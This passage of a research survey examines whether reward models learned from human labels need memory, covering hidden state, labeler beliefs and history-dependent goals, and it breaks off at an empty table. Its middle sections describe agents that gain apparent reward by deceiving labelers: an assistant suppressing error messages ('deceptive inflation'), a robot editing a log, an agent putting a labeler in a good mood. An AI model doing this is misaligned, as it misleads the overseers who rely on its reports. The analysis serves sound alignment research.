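$$\mathbb{E}[G(\tau) \mid \text{record}] = \sum_t \sum_s P(s_t = s \mid o_0, a_0, \dots, o_n)\, R(s, a_t).$$

Computing smoothed probabilities takes one extra pass, backwards through the recording. Zolnouri and Cayci already use them to fit their world model, but they compute rewards from past-only beliefs and assume that the labels follow those beliefs. This assumption is reasonable if the labeler scores each step live, and harmless if the hidden variable is a spectator, but past-only beliefs are the wrong summary in the case of keys that open chests.

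A memory that runs forwards can still get the total right by adding a correction when the evidence arrives. In the example, it would give 0.16 at the treasure, then add 0.84 if the chest opens or subtract 0.16 if it stays shut. If the beliefs are accurate, the chest opens in 16% of such runs and the corrections average zero. If they are too pessimistic, an agent gains by opening chests, even though the total is still right and the labeler doesn't care about chests.

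### Averaging before a choice and after it

Comparisons raise a different problem, because averaging returns over a hidden switch can give the wrong choice probability for a pair of runs, as an earlier example showed. Choosing different scores can correct the fit when there are only two runs, but may not when there are three.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $c$ must equal the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ plus those of choosing $b$ over $c$. Suppose the switch is on in half of all rooms and only the labeler can see it. When it is on, run $a$ is worth 4 more than $b$, and $b$ is worth 4 more than $c$. When it is off, all three are worth the same. The labeler follows the Bradley–Terry formula in every room.

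| Comparison | Switch on | Switch off | All rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ chosen over $b$ | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| $b$ chosen over $c$ | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| $a$ chosen over $c$ | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

Any scores that yield 74% for the first two comparisons predict 89% for the third, but the true figure is 75%. No set of scores fits all three, with or without memory. What would fit is an average of the choice probabilities:

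$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sum_u P(u \mid \text{both records})\, \sigma\big(G_u(\tau^1) - G_u(\tau^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $u$ is the hidden setting and $G_u$ is the return under that setting.

The problem disappears if the labeler can't see the switch either. The labeler can then work out an expected return for each run and compare the two. The averaging comes before the choice, so the Bradley–Terry form still holds. Zolnouri and Cayci assume this kind of behaviour, as do Lang and colleagues. If the labeler does see the switch, the averaging happens after the choice, when a designer pools the labels. The designer therefore needs to know what the labeler knew to choose the right formula.

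### Who lacks the state

The robot holds the key in 16% of K, C, T runs with the light off. The reward model receives positions and the light throughout, and the labeler reports an expected value when unsure.

| What the labeler sees | Score for the run | What a reward model with memory can do |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper | 1 or 0 | Predict the average, 0.16, but not the individual scores |
| Positions and the light | 0.16 | Match the score |
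| Positions only | 0.6 | Match the score, and so overrate the run |

The missing-state view fits the middle row best. In that row, the reward model and the labeler have the same evidence, and a memory that tracks the labeler's belief can reproduce every label.

In the top row, the labeler sees more than the history reveals, as with the omitted features that Tien and colleagues study. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It does limited damage when the labels are numerical scores, since squared-error regression converges on the expected value, but can do more when they are comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons in the usual Bradley–Terry way ranks options by their Borda count, which is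 the average probability that an option beats the others. This ranking can miss how much better or worse one option is than another.

Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Hidden physical facts can have the same effect. Suppose a robot's shortcut crosses a floor that is wet in one room out of five, and only the labeler can see the water. The shortcut is worth 1 more than the long way round when the floor is dry and 20 less when it is wet, which averages to 3.2 less. A labeler who always picks the better run picks the shortcut 80% of the time, so the reward model ranks it higher.

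Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking is correct, however, when the hidden context acts like independent random noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option.

They also offer a way to detect hidden context. Their models predict a distribution of values for each option instead of a single number, and a statistic called $r^2$ estimates how much of the variation in value the visible input explains. They tested this on human comparisons of chatbot replies, with one set labeled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both combined.

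The drop shows that the method can detect a missing variable, but here that variable was the labelers' instructions, which are not part of the physical state of a conversation. A low $r^2$ is therefore weak support for the missing-state view, because the missing variable could be either a fact about the world or a difference in what people were judging.

### A labeler who sees less

The bottom row of the table is the most troublesome for this view, because completing the reward model's input does not remove the need for memory. Suppose the reward model can see the gripper and the labeler sees only positions. In two runs the robot never manages to pick up the key. In one it tries K and then goes to T, and in the other it goes to T and then tries K. The two runs contain the same physical states in a different order, but the labeler scores the first 0.6 and the second 0. To match these labels,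 the reward model has to remember the visit to K, even though the labeler cares only about the key. The memory makes up for state that the *labeler* lacks. (If one applied the definition of a sequence-dependent objective to the labels alone, it would misclassify this labeler, which is a reason to separate what people believe from what they want.)

Lang and colleagues work out what happens when an agent trains on such labels. After seeing $v(\tau)$, their labeler forms a belief $B$ about the whole sequence of states, using later evidence as well as earlier, and judges the run by its expected return:

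$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid v(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau') .$$

If the states determine what the labeler sees, ordinary fitting with unlimited comparisons recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. The agent then maximises how good its runs look to the labeler.

Their software assistant first installs a driver, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1 in the version used here. When the log shows only the driver, the labeler can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. The table below applies their formulas to two settings. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and the labeler puts the probability of a hidden failure at 50%. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time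 and the labeler puts that probability at 90%.

| Policy after installing the driver | True return, setting 1 | Apparent return, setting 1 | True return, setting 2 | Apparent return, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best policy is to try the installation openly, but hiding errors looks better by a full point. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent increases both the labeler's overestimation and its own apparent return relative to the best policy. In the second setting, the assistant should stop, but the labeler is so suspicious of a short log that the assistant appears to do better by attempting an installation that will probably fail visibly. This is overjustification, where the agent reduces the labeler's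 underestimation but lowers its true return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Suppose the states determine the labeler's observations, and a policy appears optimal but is not. They also prove that this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with any truly optimal policy that does not also appear optimal. The exception they discuss is a labeler who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment, in which case apparent and true returns agree on average. Real labelers are unlikely to meet that standard, especially since training keeps changing the policy.

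People do make mistakes of this kind. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Recovering the goal from the labeler's beliefs

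The labels are more useful if the designer knows what the labeler believed. A thumbs-up for the hand in front of the ball is then evidence that the labeler values grasping. The designer can look for a return function $G$ whose expected values under the labeler's beliefs match the labels, instead of one whose values for what really happened match them.

Lang and colleagues determine how much this can recover. Let the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ turn a return function into the labeler's expected returns, one for each thing the labeler might see, and let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ turn a reward on states into a return function. With unlimited comparisons, a return function $\tilde G$ fits the labels exactly when

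$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes to $G$ that average to zero under the labeler's belief whatever the labeler sees, so they affect no comparison. The set $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the return functions that one can write as a sum of rewards on states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the ambiguity.

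The ambiguity is dangerous in the assistant's case. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the labeler thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can add 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the reward for success without suppression, and every comparison will stay the same. An agent trained on the altered reward would always suppress errors.

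In another example, a quiet success leaves the same log as no attempt, but the ambiguity is zero because rewards must be attached to states, and other runs through the same states determine them. If the reward may instead depend on the entire history, any return function is possible, so the restriction to $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ no longer excludes anything. The model could then raise the value of one of the two runs and lower the other's without affecting any label. A designer who adds unrestricted memory as a precaution therefore loses some of what the labels would otherwise determine.

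In four small simulated tests, fitting that accounted for the labeler's belief produced the truly optimal policy three times, while ordinary fitting never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the recovered returns. The harder problem is that nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible sequence of states.

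Lang and Forré therefore replace such distributions with beliefs about features, which are higher-level properties of a trajectory. If $\lambda_\omega(\tau)$ is the true strength of feature $\omega$ in a trajectory and $\epsilon_\omega(v)$ is the strength that the labeler perceives, then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\tau) R_\omega, \qquad \text{score}(v) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(v) R_\omega .$$

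The designer knows the features and the perceived strengths, and solves for the weights $R_\omega$. The ambiguity disappears if each possible trajectory's true feature strengths are a weighted sum of the perceived strengths in the examples the labeler judged.

They illustrate this with a reviewer who scores blocks of code, one of which contains a security flaw that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer notices no flaw in any block, the scores don't show how much flaws matter, and a reward model that gives flaws a positive weight can fit them perfectly. Adding one block with a flaw that the reviewer does notice solves the problem. Suppose this block scores −2 and the block with the missed flaw scores 1, and the reviewer perceives them as otherwise identical. The weight on flaws must then be −3, so a designer who knows about the missed flaw can correct the score of 1 to −2.

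In practice, a designer won't know exactly what the reviewer noticed. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of goals and scores that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet, because broadening a model can't reduce its ambiguity and may increase it. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but they call this proposal preliminary and report no experiments.

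The framework allows a feature to describe more than a single moment. A designer could include both "visited the key zone first" and "held the key at the treasure". But if the labeler perceives the two together in every run, any division of weight between them fits the scores equally well.

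## The view that the labeler's objective depends on the sequence of events

On the third view, some people want things to happen in a certain order and would still want this if they knew everything about the present. A reward model may then need memory even if nobody is mistaken or lacks information. The case for this view rests on proofs that no Markovian reward can express certain goals, and on examples of what people seem to care about.

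### Taking turns

Suppose a kitchen robot serves lunch to Ana and Ben on Monday and Tuesday, and one of them has to go first each day. The labeler approves if they take turns going first and disapproves if the same person goes first both days. By Tuesday, nothing in the kitchen shows who went first on Monday. A reward on the physical state and action can depend on the day, so it consists of four numbers: $m_A$ and $m_B$ for putting Ana or Ben first on Monday, and $t_A$ and $t_B$ for Tuesday.

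| First on Monday | First on Tuesday | Label | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | good | $m_A + t_B$ |
| Ben | Ana | good | $m_B + t_A$ |
| Ana | Ana | bad | $m_A + t_A$ |
| Ben | Ben | bad | $m_B + t_B$ |

The two good runs together contain the same four numbers as the two bad ones:

$$(m_A + t_B) + (m_B + t_A) = (m_A + t_A) + (m_B + t_B).$$

If both good runs scored higher than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of rewards works. Discounting Tuesday's rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies $t_A$ and $t_B$ by the same factor.

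Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use an example with this structure to prove that some tasks have no Markovian reward. They consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. No Markovian reward can express the example task in any of these three forms, even if the designer may also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

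Turn-taking is a harder case than the key and the treasure. With two time slots in the key room, no sum of rewards could reproduce the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. But a designer who only wanted the agent to choose the best run could give a reward of 1 for the key zone in the first slot and 1 for the treasure in the second. The totals would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the right run would have the highest total. For turn-taking, no sum of rewards even ranks the good runs above the bad ones. A Bradley–Terry model without memory that trains equally often on each pairing of a good run with a bad one can do no better than chance. One bit of memory again solves the problem.

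Some tasks without a Markovian reward don't need memory. One of the examples from Abel and colleagues is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markovian reward can express this task. A Markovian reward gives each state a set of best actions, and any policy that always picks from those sets is optimal. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then so is going left in some squares and up in others. Remembering the last move would solve this.

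By the same reasoning, no Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Memory would not help here, because a random policy's expected return is an average over the runs it might produce, so some policy without randomness always does at least as well. In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so nobody who judges trajectories could tell them apart. The general theorem is therefore weaker evidence for the third view than the turn-taking example.

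Abel and colleagues also estimated how often such failures occur. For each setting of a small simulated environment, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markovian reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real labelers have such goals, but they suggest that the failures are not confined to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward for a finite environment or establish that none exists.

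### Two aims with different patience

A history-dependent goal can also arise from combining two Markovian goals. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis describes a person who chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% of its value with each day of delay. The value of a plan, as judged today, is the sum of the discounted values of its days of work and play.

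| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person plays again. Repeating this every day leads to the worst plan in the table.

The person can avoid this only if tomorrow's choice respects today's weighting. Let $w_i$ be today's weight on aim $i$ and $\gamma_i$ the discount factor for that aim. From today's standpoint, tomorrow's value of aim $i$ counts with weight $w_i\gamma_i$. If tomorrow's weights are $w_i'$ and the person discounts the combined value by a common factor $\gamma$, the two standpoints agree when

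$$w_i \gamma_i = \gamma\, w_i' .$$

If the weights never change, every $\gamma_i$ must equal $\gamma$. Two aims with different discount factors therefore need weights that change over time. After the first day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. With these weights, working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the person starts working.

Pitis proves a general version of this result. Suppose the preferences under each aim, and under the combination, follow the standard axioms of expected utility and rank tomorrow's options the same way today as they will tomorrow. Suppose also that two options are equally good under the combination whenever they are equally good under every separate aim. Then no Markovian combination can handle aims with arbitrary discount factors. A combination does exist if the weights may depend on history, and it needs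 only one extra number per aim. The aims may also belong to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot but differ in patience.

In this example, history dependence comes from requirements of rationality, and the person without memory behaves badly. A need for memory is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

The memory in the example is very simple, however, because with fixed discount factors the weights depend only on how many days have passed. A timed reward would also work, giving $0.5 \times 0.5^t$ for play and $0.3 \times 0.9^t$ for work on day $t$, counting from day 0. A timed reward would not have helped with turn-taking, though. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action, in which case two runs of equal length can lead to different weights.

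Consistency also has a drawback, since the first day's preferences govern every later day. As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the influence of old weights fade. In one numerical example, a person's preferences shift over ten days towards playing every tenth day. If the old weights never fade, the person plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences but doesn't reflect the new ones. If the old weights fade at once, the person plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth only 2.635 by the first day's preferences. If 90% of the old weights are kept at each step, the person plays for one day, works for 14 and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105.

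### A labeler whose mood has a history

Kausik and colleagues (ICLR 2025) model a visible world with Markovian dynamics and a labeler with a hidden inner state, such as a mood. The inner state may depend on everything that has happened, including earlier inner states. The reward depends on the inner state, the visible state and the action.

This resembles a partially observable problem in which the mood is hidden. Kausik and colleagues explain that the known results for such problems don't apply here because they assume the visible and hidden states together are Markovian, while the mood can depend on the whole conversation. Even if the theory is restricted to moods that depend only on the previous step, there may be far more hidden states than observations, and the number of hidden states can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The only guarantees for such problems that Kausik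 and colleagues know of require that the agent sees its reward and that the reward depends only on visible states, neither of which is true here.

Treating the whole history as the state avoids these difficulties, but learning then becomes very slow. Kausik and colleagues measure the cost by regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ episodes. Let $S$ be the number of visible states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and suppose feedback arrives at $p$ of those steps. One of their algorithms keeps every model of the world and the labeler that is still plausible, and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

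$$\Big(pS\sqrt{HA} + \sum_h \sqrt{d_{E,h}\, d_{C,h}}\Big)\sqrt{T},$$

where the sum runs over the steps with feedback. The first term is the cost of learning how the world moves. The second is the cost of learning the rewards, and $d_{E,h}$ and $d_{C,h}$ measure how varied the candidate reward functions are at step $h$.

If the learner treated each history as a state, the first term would grow exponentially with $H$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about $10^{32}$ possible histories, whereas $S\sqrt{HA}$ is about 89. The first term avoids this growth because the learner learns the visible world's dynamics once instead of separately for every history. The second term can still be exponential.

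The agent needs memory too. In one of their examples, it should take one action until a certain state first appears, and the other action from then on. After the first step, that state has a 50% chance of appearing at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent with memory can succeed every time, but one that knows only the current state and the time succeeds at most 75% of the time.

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show how much the timing of feedback matters. The lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options each. It can click at a digit only if every digit so far is right, and even then the click may be too faint to hear. An agent that listens at each digit can find the digits one at a time. With six digits, ten options each and clear clicks, it needs at most 60 tries. If it learns only at the end whether the whole combination was right, it may need a million. Kausik and colleagues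 prove that with feedback only at the end, every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{A^H T}$.

Even with feedback at every step, the regret bound above remains exponential for the lock, because the algorithm learns each step's reward separately and doesn't use what it has learned about earlier digits. Another algorithm, which ties its estimate at each step to its estimate at the next, has a bound in which the difficulty of the lock is $A$ instead of roughly $A^H$. A designer who collects one label per trajectory is in the same position as the agent that gets feedback only from the final click, so some history-dependent goals will be impractical to learn even if the reward model has plenty of memory.

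These results show how much harder learning becomes when the labeler's objective depends on history, but not that real labelers have such objectives. A real lock stores its progress in its mechanism, where someone could inspect it, so it counts as missing state under the definitions used here. As evidence about people's inner states, Kausik and colleagues cite neuroscience research and do not analyse labels.

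### The smallest memory a preference needs

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how much of the past a preference really depends on. The setting comes from economics. A person decides how much to consume in each of a finite number of periods, while an outside state changes according to fixed probabilities. The person can compare any history followed by any plan with any other such pair. Haskell merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

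- they end in the same physical state;
- the person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both;
- they remain equivalent after any next step that they share.

The last condition makes it possible to update the memory step by step, as with the delivery variables of Bacchus and colleagues. The second condition requires more than identical choices. If a person would make the same decisions after a happy year as after a miserable one, but would find every future a little worse after the miserable year, the two histories stay separate.

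Each group of merged histories becomes one value of the memory. Haskell proves, under axioms that include consistency over time, that these values and the physical state are enough to evaluate plans step by step. The memory is minimal, since any other memory that is enough for this must make at least the same distinctions. The preferences alone determine the memory, so nobody has to guess which variable to track.

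A simple example is a person who enjoys consumption only to the extent that it exceeds a habit level $z$, which moves halfway towards the latest consumption $c$ each period. If $z$ starts at 2, consuming 4 and then 2 moves it to 3 and then 2.5. Consuming 2 and then 3 leaves it at 2 and then moves it to 2.5. If the outside state is also the same, the two histories are equivalent from then on, and $z$ can replace the whole record.

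The same test separates the two readings of the key and treasure example when someone has taken the key away. If the labeler cares about holding the key, histories with and without a visit to the key zone merge, and there is no preference memory. If the labeler wants the visit itself, the histories stay separate, and the minimal memory is one bit.

This answer depends on what counts as physical. In Haskell's model, the person's decisions don't affect the outside state, so the examples of preference memory include wealth and a stock of durable goods. Under the definition used here, both belong to the physical state, because anyone could check a bank balance or count the furniture. Habit is a better example.

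### Beliefs and tastes

Some preference memory concerns what a person expects and some concerns what the person wants. Haskell separates the two by looking at where memory enters the evaluation of a plan. If $s$ is the physical state, $m$ the memory and $c$ current consumption, the value of a plan has the form

$$U = W\big(s, m, c, M(s, m, \tilde u)\big),$$

where $\tilde u$ lists the value of continuing from each possible next state. The function $M$ turns this uncertain future into a single number, and $W$ combines that number with the value of consuming now. Belief memory is the part of $m$ that affects $M$, and taste memory is the part that affects $W$. A person who updates the probabilities of several theories about the economy has belief memory, while a person with a habit has taste memory.

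Haskell gives two conditions under which one can split the whole memory into a belief part and a taste part. Rectangularity requires the same range of memories to be possible in every physical state, so that one can speak of the same memory in different states. Exhaustiveness requires any two different memories to differ in their effect on $M$ or $W$. Even when both hold, the split depends on which memories one treats as the same across physical states. The two parts can also influence each other over time. In one example, optimism raises the standard by which a person judges later consumption.

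Belief memory roughly matches the view that history makes up for missing state, and taste memory matches the view that the goal depends on history. The first match is only rough because Haskell's belief part also includes attitudes to risk. If someone becomes more cautious after an accident without thinking another one more likely, their "belief" memory changes even though they have no new information.

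In the cases that Haskell calls entangled, one variable does both jobs. In one example, a person's anxiety $m$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises after disasters and falls in normal times. The evaluation is

$$M = m\,\tilde u(\text{disaster}) + (1-m)\,\tilde u(\text{normal}), \qquad W = u(c) - \lambda m^2 + \beta M,$$

where $u(c)$ is the enjoyment of consumption, $\lambda$ the direct cost of being anxious and $\beta$ a discount factor. Anxiety makes disaster seem more likely, and it also makes the present less pleasant. Haskell notes that the person's behaviour may reflect either effect. In this particular formula, the disasters don't depend on what the person does, so the direct cost is the same for every plan. Choices after a given history would then reveal only the pessimism, and one would need ratings of how good life is after different histories to find the cost.

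A reward model could face the same ambiguity. Suppose a household robot drops a glass, and its owner then gives lower scores to every run in which it carries glasses. The owner may think the robot is clumsy, in which case evidence of a better gripper should restore the scores. Or the owner may now find it unpleasant to watch the robot carry glasses, in which case the robot should do so when nobody is in the kitchen. If both are true, a single memory variable will predict the labels without showing how much each reason matters.

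### Whether any history can count as state

State augmentation can make any of these goals Markovian. For example, the kitchen robot's state could include who went first on Monday. A sceptic could conclude that a "non-Markovian goal" is just a badly described goal.

This objection is mathematically correct, but the claim was always relative to a given state. Abel and colleagues assume that the environment, including its states and actions, is fixed before the designer chooses a task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise describes their result as a limit on rewards that are Markovian in the same state space, and notes that constructing a new state in a simple way can resolve the counterexample.

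A relative claim can still be informative if the state is defined independently of the labels. The physical state, as defined here, meets this condition because one can list what belongs to it without consulting the labeler. A designer who instead adds a variable whenever one seems necessary to explain the labels will always end up with a Markovian reward, but will learn nothing about why the variable was necessary.

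The labeler's objective can depend on past events even when the present state contains traces of them, such as the robot's log or Ana's memory of Monday's lunch, because those traces can be wrong. Suppose Ana went first on Monday, but the log lists Ben and everyone has forgotten what happened. If the labeler really cares about taking turns, Ben should still go first on Tuesday. A reward based on the log would be higher if Ana went first, and would also give a robot that can edit the log a reason to falsify it.

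In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a Markovian reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, the log might always be right in one building, while a fault always swaps the names in another. In the first building, the designer can reward serving the person whose name is not in the log, and in the second, serving the person whose name is in it. No single reward based on the log works in both buildings, although "take turns" means the same thing in each.

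The third view is about states that are coarse enough for someone to inspect and use. A more extreme form of the objection appeals instead to the exact present state of every particle. If the laws of physics never destroy information, that state determines the past, and some immensely complicated function of it would reveal who ate first. No goal described in terms of that state would depend on the sequence of events. The point is fair, but no reward model will ever receive such a description.

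### Wanting an order and being swayed by one

If a labeler's judgements do depend on the order of events, the labeler may or may not endorse that dependence on reflection. Promises are a clear case where many people would. Suppose two gardeners have identical gardens, each with an old tree, and only one of them promised a neighbour, who has since died, to keep the tree. If nobody wrote the promise down, inspecting the gardens would reveal no difference, but many people would judge the gardeners differently for cutting down the tree.

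While a patient is awake, their willingness to have an operation is a fact about the present, and a reward on the physical state can depend on it. Under anaesthetic, the patient has no present wishes to consult, so consent depends on whether they agreed beforehand. A signed form is good evidence that they did, but forging a form doesn't make it true that they agreed.

Fair procedure does not always require memory either. If a labeler wants an official to allocate a flat by lottery, a reward for drawing lots may be enough. But taking turns requires memory, because whether an action is fair today depends on who benefited last time.

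Biases in judging can produce similar labels. A labeler might forgive a poor run because its last few seconds went well, or mark down everything that follows an early mistake. Psychologists have studied such effects in how people rate past experiences. One way to tell a bias from a goal is to ask the labeler. Many labelers would probably disown these judgements if someone pointed them out, but few would disown the wish to keep a promise. The test is imperfect, since people can invent reasons for a judgement they have already made. The same pattern may also be a bias in one person and a considered wish in another. For example, one person may merely remember a holiday more fondly because it ended well, while another really wants it to end well.

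The distinction affects which parts of a reward model the designer should use to train an agent. Suppose a label is the sum of two parts,

$$\text{label}(\tau) = G(\tau) + b(\tau),$$

where $G$ is what the labeler would endorse and $b$ is the effect of bias. A model that predicts labels needs both parts, and either may require memory. The agent should train on $G$ alone. If $G$ depends on order, the agent also needs a reliable record of the relevant events.

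For example, suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each room it cleans, and its owner adds 2 points if the last room looks spotless. In one run, the robot cleans five rooms but the last still looks shabby, so it scores 5. In another, it cleans four and the last looks spotless, so it scores 6. The designer should subtract the extra points and prefer the first run if they are a bias, but keep them and prefer the second if the owner cares about finishing in a spotless room.

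Kausik and colleagues do not separate the two parts. Their agent maximises total reward with the labeler's inner state included, and they argue that ignoring inner states is bad for alignment. That is reasonable if the inner state carries something the labeler endorses, such as the memory of a promise. If it is only a mood, the agent could gain by putting the labeler in a good mood early on, so that the labeler rates later work more favourably. The designer therefore needs evidence beyond the labels to decide which inner states belong to the goal, because any $G$ and $b$ with the same sum predict the labels equally well.

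## What human labels show about dependence on history

Promises and turn-taking show that a person's goal can depend on history. How often real labels depend on history is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied a version of it for decades by asking people to rate whole episodes, and since 2023 several groups have fitted reward models with and without memory to the same human labels. Engineers have mostly kept the summed reward. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most methods for learning from preferences still closely follow the framework of Christiano and colleagues.

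### Peaks, endings and duration

If people rated an episode by adding up how each moment felt, prolonging an unpleasant episode would always make its rating worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman tested this in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993) with 32 students and 12 short films. Some films were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and others were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each student saw half the films at full length and about the first third of each of the others. They moved a knob while watching to report how they felt, then marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line. The table shows how well different measures predicted the overall ratings.

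| Measure | Correlation, pleasant films | Correlation, unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Most extreme moment (peak) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Last ten seconds (end) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end added together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, with peak and end held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Nearly tripling the length of the unpleasant films raised the average displeasure only from 55 to 65. Even this rise had little to do with duration itself, because the students felt worse and worse as those films went on. The longer version of a film of waves got a lower pleasure rating than the shorter one, although the students' feelings stayed positive throughout. The evidence that endings influenced the ratings was weaker than the evidence for peaks. With the peak held constant, the feeling at the end correlated 0.25 with the ratings of pleasant films and 0.04 with those of unpleasant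 films.

Later work supports the main pattern. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 effect sizes and found that peak and end had a correlation of 0.58 with the overall rating (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well as peak and end did.

That last result matters for reward learning, where people usually compare clips of equal length. The sum of the rewards is then the average times a constant, so both rank the clips in the same order. Duration neglect can't cause errors in such comparisons, and a summed reward may predict people's choices about as well as a peak-and-end rule.

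A reward that depends only on the current discomfort can fail to fit people's judgements when episodes differ in length. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier study in which people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. A memoryless reward could fit this judgement by giving a discomfort of 4 a positive reward. But suppose people rate an episode's unpleasantness by the average of its peak and its end. Adding a 4 then lowers the rating of 2, 5, 8 from 8 to 6, but raises the rating of a single 2 from 2 to 4. A sum of memoryless rewards can't match both changes, because the added 4 gets the same reward in each case. A model that remembers the worst discomfort so far and the latest one can match both if each step's reward is the change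 in their average, with the sign reversed.

People also give the end of an experience special weight only if they think it is the end. In another experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, students talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. How they felt in the last session strongly predicted their view of the whole relationship if they thought it was over, but not at all if they expected to continue another day. A labeler who knows that a clip comes from the middle of a longer run may therefore give its last frame no special weight.

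The films also provide more direct evidence of preference memory. The researchers chose films whose content hardly changed and asked 20 more viewers about them. In 83% of answers about the unpleasant films, viewers said the content had stayed the same, but in 72% they said their feelings had got worse. The reaction to a scene therefore depended on how long the person had been watching. However, these viewers were reporting their own feelings, and someone who gets bored watching a robot walk wouldn't necessarily say that it is walking worse.

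### The Preference Transformer experiments

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drew on this psychology to design a reward model. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to process each step together with the steps before it. The estimated return of a clip is

$$\hat G(\tau) = \sum_t w_t(\tau)\, \hat r_t(H_t),$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip. The weights allow a fall or a sharp turn to count for more than an ordinary step. If they are all 1 and $\hat r_t$ ignores the past, the formula reduces to the usual sum.

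The researchers themselves labeled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each task. They fitted three reward models to these labels: a memoryless network, the LSTM of Early and colleagues, and the transformer. They then trained agents on the learned rewards with IQL, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recordings. They repeated the experiment with labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher total of the benchmark's own Markovian reward.

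| Tasks (four of each) | Labels from | No memory | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
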